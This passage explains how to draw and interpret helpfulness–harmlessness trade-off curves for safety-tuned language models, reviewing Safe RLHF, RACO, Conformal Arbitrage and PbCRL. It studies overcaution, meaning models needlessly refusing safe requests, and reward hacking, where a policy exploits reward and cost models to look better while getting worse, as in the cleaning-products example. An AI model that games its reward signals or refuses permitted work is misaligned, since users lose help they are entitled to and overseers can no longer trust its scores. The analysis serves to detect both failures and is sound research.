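These results are hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' own tests, in which the third-round cost model classified 85.88% of answers correctly. The prompts were different, and under Pandit and colleagues' labels, any information with a possible malicious use counts as unsafe, whatever the user's intent.

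Even a cost model with 86% accuracy flags mostly harmless answers once harmful ones are rare. Suppose it classifies 86% of safe answers and 86% of harmful ones correctly, and 2.45% of the policy's answers are harmful, as in Dai and colleagues' final round. It would flag about 158 of every 1,000 answers, and only 21 of those would be harmful. Training the policy further to lower the cost would then mostly penalize harmless answers, and the policy could become evasive again.

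The developer therefore needs people to label a sample of the tuned policy's answers, including some that the cost model passed and some that it flagged. If they find nothing harmful in 300 randomly chosen answers that passed, probably fewer than 1% of all passing answers are harmful.

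## Drawing and reading a reward–safety curve

Training one model shows the result of only one safety limit. To compare looser and stricter limits, a developer can train several models at different settings and plot their helpfulness against their harmlessness. The shape of the curve depends on the prompts, the judges and the training method, as well as on any real conflict between the two qualities.

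### Plotting the points

The developer first chooses what to vary: a fixed weight ν in training on reward − ν × cost, the limit on average cost, or a threshold that applies while the model generates answers. Everything else should stay the same, including the starting model, the training prompts and the KL penalty. Each setting has its own turning point, so the developer should use one rule to choose a checkpoint from every run rather than use the final one.

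Each model then answers the same held-out prompts. Judges not used in training score helpfulness and harmlessness separately, for example as win rates against one fixed opponent. The developer plots each model as a point with error bars on both axes. These bars cover only the variation from sampling prompts and verdicts, so the developer also needs two or three training runs per setting to see how much the random seed affects the results.

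The last step is to mark the Pareto front, which consists of the models that no other measured model dominates. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which one model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

### An invented example with five models

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
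|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 65% |
| D | 50% | 85% |
| E | 74% | 58% |

B beats C on both measures, so C is not on the front. The other four are.

Suppose the developer picks the model with the highest value of w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness. This selects D when w is below 0.43, B when w is between 0.43 and 0.67, and A when w is above 0.67. No value of w selects E, because E scores higher than B only when w is above 0.75 and higher than A only when w is below 0.57. On the plot, E lies where the front dips below the straight line from A to B. Chen and colleagues note that sweeping the weights of a sum can miss such parts of a front. Setting a limit on one of the scores can find them. For example, if the developer requires a harmlessness win rate of at least 55%, E is the most helpful model that qualifies.

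But the developer can do better than E without training anything. Win rates are averages over prompts, so sending a random 40% of prompts to A and the rest to B gives 74% for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. This mixture matches E on helpfulness and beats it by 4 points on harmlessness. Any intermediate model should therefore have to beat a random mixture of its neighbours.

Sampling error can change which models are on the front. With 400 comparisons per model, E's 4-point lead over B in helpfulness has a standard error of 3.2 points. There is about a 10% chance that E would look no more helpful than B and drop off the front.

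Error can also create a front where there is no trade-off. A front always slopes downwards, because a model that another model beats on both measures is left off it. Suppose seven models are equally good and the errors in the two measures are independent. There is a 6 in 7 chance that different models come top on the two measures, in which case the front contains at least two models and looks like a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The average number of models on the front is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6.

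Some researchers summarise a front by the area it covers, measured from a reference point in the lower left. From (40, 40), the example's area divides into four vertical strips:

10 × 45 + 20 × 30 + 4 × 18 + 6 × 10 = 1,182

From (50, 50), the area is 20 × 20 + 4 × 8 = 432. A and D now add nothing because each lies on the edge of the region that counts. The choice of reference point can also reverse a comparison between methods. A rival method with a single model at (72, 72) covers a smaller area from the first reference point (1,024 against 1,182) but a larger one from the second (484 against 432). An area therefore means little without its reference point, and a developer choosing one model needs the individual points.

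### Three measured curves

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, whose weight on cost changes during training, with training at seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers wrote some of the evaluation prompts for their 14 categories of harm, took others from public datasets, and got the rest by setting aside a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks on the model.

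The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues conclude that a changing weight handles the conflict better than a fixed one.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) drew a curve without training anything. Each prompt came with two ready-made replies, which GPT-4.1 scored for helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety. If one reply's score was higher by more than a threshold, the method chose that reply. Otherwise, a simple rule standing in for a human safety judge chose the reply that annotators had rated less harmful on a scale from 0 to 3.

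The threshold comes from a set of n calibration prompts. The method takes the smallest threshold for which

n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The loss measures how much worse the chosen reply is than the safer one, B is the largest possible loss, and α is the developer's limit on the expected loss. The second term allows for the next prompt having a loss of B. If new prompts resemble the calibration prompts, the expected loss on them is at most α. Changing α changes the threshold, and a higher threshold sends more prompts to the safety rule, so varying α traces the curve.

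Overman and Bayati started with about 90,000 prompts and kept only the 3,552 where the more helpful reply was less safe (higher in severity). They calibrated on 500 prompts, tested on 500 others, and repeated this 30 times. They used the dataset's existing labels as the judge on both axes. The table's last column shows a random mixture of GPT-4.1 and the safety rule with the same excess severity.

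| Setting | Excess severity | Chose the more helpful reply | Random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | – |
| α = 0.5 | 0.482 | 44.3% | 41.5% |
| α = 0.3 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 28.8% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 19.9% |
| Safety rule alone | 0 | 15.6% | – |

The method met its limit at every setting and beat the random mixture by 1 to 4 points. That advantage isn't guaranteed, since in a separate experiment that traded accuracy against price, the same method did about a point worse than random mixing at its loosest setting.

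Two of the numbers are odd. The safety rule chose the more helpful reply 15.6% of the time, though on these prompts the safer reply should never be the more helpful one. This is probably because the dataset's severity labels disagree with its separate labels for which reply is safer. GPT-4.1 alone chose the more helpful reply only 51.9% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Chen and colleagues trained models directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They started from DPO, with one loss for helpfulness comparisons and one for harmlessness. The usual approach adds the two losses' gradients in proportion to fixed weights to get the direction of each training step. When the gradients conflict, the step can reduce the heavily weighted loss while increasing the other. Their method, RACO, adds a correction that favours the objective the step would help least. It also caps each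 objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it, because an uncapped correction can push too far towards the less important objective.

RACO was tested on BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related prompts, with two versions each of Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B and five weights from 0.2 to 0.8. It generally gave a better front than two other methods that use no reward model. The judges were the public reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, and the training comparisons also came from that project's data. RACO's policies and their judges could therefore have learned the same labelling errors.

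GPT-5.1 also compared RACO's answers with those of the two other methods. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%, depending on the model, the weight and the opposing method. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each comes from only 83 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. A 95% interval would then be up to 11 points wide on either side, so many of these win rates are compatible with an even split.

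### A conflict between goals or the limits of a method

A measured curve shows only what particular models achieved, so a downward slope doesn't prove that making a model safer must make it less helpful. A better method might improve both qualities. For some requests, however, such as one for a bank robbery plan, a model can't be both safe and fully helpful.

In principle, a changing weight can't reach any point that a fixed weight misses. A developer can always mix two policies, so the attainable combinations of average reward and average cost form a convex set. For KL-penalised training, this means the best policy under a cost limit is also the best policy for some fixed weight. Safe RLHF's advantage over the seven weights must therefore have another source. The best weight may lie between two that Dai and colleagues tried, such as 2 and 5, or a changing weight may make training easier.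 Retraining with the weight fixed at the value where Safe RLHF's multiplier settled would help distinguish these explanations.

The KL penalty may also differ between the methods. Dai and colleagues' implementation of Safe RLHF puts half of the penalty in the reward and half in the cost, so that training maximises

reward − λ × cost − β × (1 + λ)/2 × KL

With λ = 0.2, the penalty for moving away from the reference model has a weight of 0.6β in Safe RLHF, compared with β in the paper's ordinary RLHF. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary penalty, Safe RLHF could move the model further from the reference than those runs did whenever λ was below 1.

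In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) provide a clearer case of a curve limited by training. They tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the answers. Their method, PbCRL, changes how the cost model learns from unsafe examples. All the methods used the same reward and cost models for scoring.

| Training | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Average reward | Average cost |
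|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

Training on reward alone also made the answers less harmful, presumably compared with the model before tuning. This is plausible for a small, weak starting model, since clearer and more relevant answers may also be safer. The constrained methods did better on both qualities, so the reward-only model was not on the front.

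The reward-only run scored a lower reward than a constrained run. A constraint removes options, so it can't raise the highest reward that a policy can reach under the same KL penalty. The reward-only run must therefore have stopped short of its best possible reward or used a stricter penalty. Li and colleagues built on Dai and colleagues' code, so the different KL penalty may explain part of the gap. The comparison of these three models doesn't show that safety training makes models more helpful, either.

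Two methods can also land at different places on the same curve. Chen and colleagues give a small worked example in which the two objectives disagree completely, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. After 100 steps, the losses were:

| Method | Loss on the objective with weight 0.05 | Loss on the objective with weight 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 |
| Correction without a cap | 1.77 | 0.19 |
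| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 |

In this example, the best attainable pairs of losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), for p between 0 and 1. All three rows fit that formula to within rounding, so the methods have stopped at different points on one front, and none is better than the others. RACO appears to protect the minor objective with little harm to the main one, but it would eventually reach the same point as the weighted sum, with losses of about 3.0 and 0.05. It is therefore fairer to compare whole fronts, or models with equal harmlessness, than methods at equal weights.

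The conflict in Overman and Bayati's curve has two sources. They chose prompts on which the two labels disagreed, so some trade-off was certain. The curve's height depended on the scorer, GPT-4.1, whose helpfulness scores barely agreed with the annotators'. With a scorer that agreed perfectly with the annotators, the curve would have started at 100% instead of 52%, though with more severe replies.

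### Tension inside the reward model

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict before any policy training, when one reward model has to learn both. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on Bai and colleagues' comparisons. They trained six sizes of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on helpfulness data only, harmlessness data only, and both, with three random seeds for each combination.

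The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. Tanwar and Atanasova took all the test items that at least one specialised model got right and counted how many the mixed model also got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. The mixed models mostly retained simple behaviour, including 87% of the correct choices on refusing offensive requests, but they retained only 25% on one test of whether an answer stays on the subject.

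They then looked for the neurons that were most active for each objective. Nearly half of these were the same for both objectives, although the shared neurons made up less than 5% of the network. Copying the shared neurons' activity from a specialised model into the mixed model shifted the mixed model's scores towards the specialised model's objective, so copying from the two specialised models had opposite effects.

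This is good evidence that the objectives interfere with each other in small reward models, but weaker evidence that the goals themselves conflict. Bai and colleagues' larger models showed much less interference, so part of it probably comes from limited capacity. The lack of good answers in the harmlessness data may explain some of the rest.

The specialised models also seem to have learned to score answers by how forthcoming they were, a cruder measure than helpfulness or harmlessness. On an easy set of chatbot answers, helpfulness-only models scored the better answer higher 87% of the time and harmlessness-only models 18%. On a set where the worse answer has superficial appeal, the figures were 23% and 74%. Results so far below 50% suggest that the helpfulness-only models favoured full, forthcoming answers and the harmlessness-only models penalised them, whatever their quality. A curve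 drawn with such models would partly measure how forthcoming the answers were.

### How prompts and judges bend a curve

The mix of prompts can change how much a gain in safety appears to lower the reward score. Suppose a permissive model and a cautious one score very differently on harmful requests but almost the same on ordinary ones. The gap between their average scores would then grow with the share of harmful requests in the prompt set.

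| Prompts | Permissive: helpfulness, harmlessness | Cautious: helpfulness, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 70%, 30% | 40%, 70% |
| Ordinary requests | 60%, 50% | 58%, 50% |
| 90% harmful, 10% ordinary | 69%, 32% | 42%, 68% |
| 10% harmful, 90% ordinary | 61%, 48% | 56%, 52% |

On the first mixture, the cautious model scores 27 points lower on helpfulness and 36 points higher on harmlessness. On the second, the differences are 5 and 4 points. The models are the same, but the cautious one loses 0.76 points of helpfulness per point of harmlessness gained on the first mixture and 1.2 on the second. Neither ratio applies to real users unless the mixture resembles what they ask. It is better to plot the two kinds of prompt separately and combine them afterwards.

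Chen and colleagues' sample answers also illustrate this. When a user asked for a sexually explicit scene, a model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 gave a one-line refusal, while one with a weight of 0.5 declined but offered to write a romantic scene instead. When a user said they had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended nothing had happened, both models gave nearly the same advice.

A judge's instructions can make the helpfulness and harmlessness axes overlap. In their published instructions for GPT-4's harmlessness verdicts, Dai and colleagues list the 14 categories of harm, but also ask for a higher score if the answer follows the user's instructions. They add that once an answer is safe, it "has to try to bring more helpful information". A judge that follows these instructions will prefer a helpful safe answer to a bare refusal. That is reasonable for choosing a product, but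 it means the harmlessness axis partly measures helpfulness, so the two qualities will seem to conflict less than they do.

Chen and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to give one overall verdict that considered both helpfulness and harmlessness but put harmlessness first. Under that rule, a model on the front could lose if it gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which is how the researchers explain some of RACO's lower win rates. Because the verdict combines both qualities, it can't be used as the measure for either axis.

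Reusing the training cost model as the judge usually makes the method that trained against it look safer than it is. If a fixed-weight model and a constrained model are equally safe, but only the constrained model has learned to avoid words that the cost model penalizes, the plot will show the constrained model as safer. Using a new cost model trained on the same labels removes only part of this advantage. Dai and colleagues made their scatter plots of reward and cost with new models trained on data from all three rounds, so the plots are less independent than the human ratings in the same paper.

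### High reward and low cost together

A policy that exploits the reward model and the cost model together can land in the best corner of a plot, so a point there does not prove that a method has avoided the trade-off.

Training on reward − λ × cost favours answers whose reward is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and vary as much as true quality, half of the apparent improvement on each axis is error, as with a single score.

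Systematic errors in the reward and cost models can make a decline look like progress, rather than only exaggerate real progress. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A plain answer that names the products and the toxic gases they release gets a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 0.6, because the cost model reacts to the alarming words. A long, friendly answer that only advises reading the labels gets a reward of 2.0 and a cost of −1.5. Training favours the second answer at any positive λ, although it is less helpful and less safe. The average reward rises and the average cost falls while judged helpfulness and safety get worse.

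Li and colleagues measured the cost half of this problem in simulated robot tasks, where the true cost is known. One of their baselines learned its cost model much as Safe RLHF does. The limit on the learned cost was zero.

| Task | Learned cost at the end | True cost | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.12 | 27.0 | 20 |
| Push | 1.62 | 41.9 | 35 |
| Button | −0.51 | 50.8 | 40 |

The learned cost ended at or near its limit in all three tasks, but the true cost exceeded the limit by 20% to 35%. Li and colleagues attribute this to rare failures with very high costs. A cost model trained on comparisons can rank these failures correctly and still underestimate their size, which makes its estimate of the average cost too low. Their method requires the cost model to score unsafe examples some distance above the boundary, and it kept the true cost within the limit in all three tasks.

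The cost models' classification accuracy would not have revealed the fault. In the Button task, the baseline's cost model classified 82% of examples correctly and PbCRL's 80%, yet only PbCRL's policy stayed within the true limit. Robot tasks have a different kind of cost from conversation, so the error may differ in size there.

A developer can look for this problem by plotting the same language models twice, once with scores from the reward models used in training and once with outside judgments. If the outermost language models in the first plot move inwards in the second, they have probably exploited the reward models. Plotting several checkpoints from each run shows whether judged quality was falling while the reward scores were still improving.

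### Counting needless refusals

A model that refuses everything is harmless on most tests, so a reward–safety curve also needs a measure of excessive caution on safe requests. The simplest is the needless refusal rate, the share of safe requests that the model refuses. It should appear alongside the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 3% of harmful requests, but one refuses 2% of safe requests and the other refuses 25%. They would score the same on a test that contains only harmful requests, even though most users would notice the difference.

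Ordinary safe requests rarely provoke refusals, so researchers also use safe requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. XSTest pairs such requests with unsafe ones. Tanwar and Atanasova used a version in which a reward model chooses between an answer and a refusal. Their harmlessness-only models chose the refusal in 98.7% of the cases where refusing was right, but chose the answer in only 5.8% of the cases where answering was right. A reward model that always chose the refusal would score 100% and 0%, so these models had learned little more than to choose refusals, which neither half of the test would have shown alone.

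A model's refusal rate on deliberately confusing requests is a poor guide to how often it refuses in ordinary use. If such requests make up 1% of what users ask, refusing a quarter of them affects one request in 400. The developer should report the rate on ordinary requests as well.

Counting refusals by their opening words is unreliable. Dai and colleagues describe a first-round model that declined to name an ideal murder weapon, discussed suitable ones anyway, and then declined again. A keyword count would record that answer as a safe refusal. It would also count a one-line refusal the same as a refusal that offers a useful alternative. Human or model judges should therefore sort answers into at least three groups (full answers, partial or redirected answers, and bare refusals) and judge harm separately.

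OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 to encourage the middle group. Earlier ChatGPT models learned to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes training that bases the reward on the answer instead. Answers that break OpenAI's safety policy are penalised, more heavily for serious breaches, and other answers are rewarded for being helpful. A refusal that gives a reason and offers a safe alternative can earn some of that reward.

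The change matters most for dual-use requests, where a general explanation is safe but detailed instructions could help someone do harm. In biology, for example, a model can explain how a process works without giving a laboratory protocol. The new training improved safety, especially on dual-use requests, and substantially increased helpfulness, both in controlled experiments and in comparisons of released models. The remaining failures were also less severe. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence because released models differ in many other ways. OpenAI ran the evaluations itself under its own policy, so outside judges might rate the responses differently. Still, the results suggest that part of the earlier trade-off came from giving the model only two options.

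### A checklist for published curves

- What changed from point to point? Look for differences in the KL penalty, the amount of training or the starting model that could explain the result.
- Did the researchers choose every checkpoint by the same rule, and did they choose it on different prompts from those in the plot?
- Who judged each axis? Discount results from the training reward or cost model, and to a lesser extent from models trained on the same labels.
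- What did the judges' instructions ask for? A harmlessness score that rewards helpful answers is not a separate axis.
- What share of the prompts were harmful, borderline and ordinary? If the researchers selected prompts for conflict, the slope says nothing about typical use.
- Are there error bars on both axes and several training runs per setting? Gaps of 3 or 4 points need more than a few hundred prompts.
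- Does each intermediate model beat a random mixture of its neighbours?
- Does the baseline have enough settings? Weights of 2 and 5 can leave the best one untested.
- If there is an area, what is the reference point, and does the ranking survive a different one?
- How often does each model refuse safe requests, and how severe are the harmful answers that remain?
- Do people who read the answers from the best corner of the plot agree that they are both helpful and safe?
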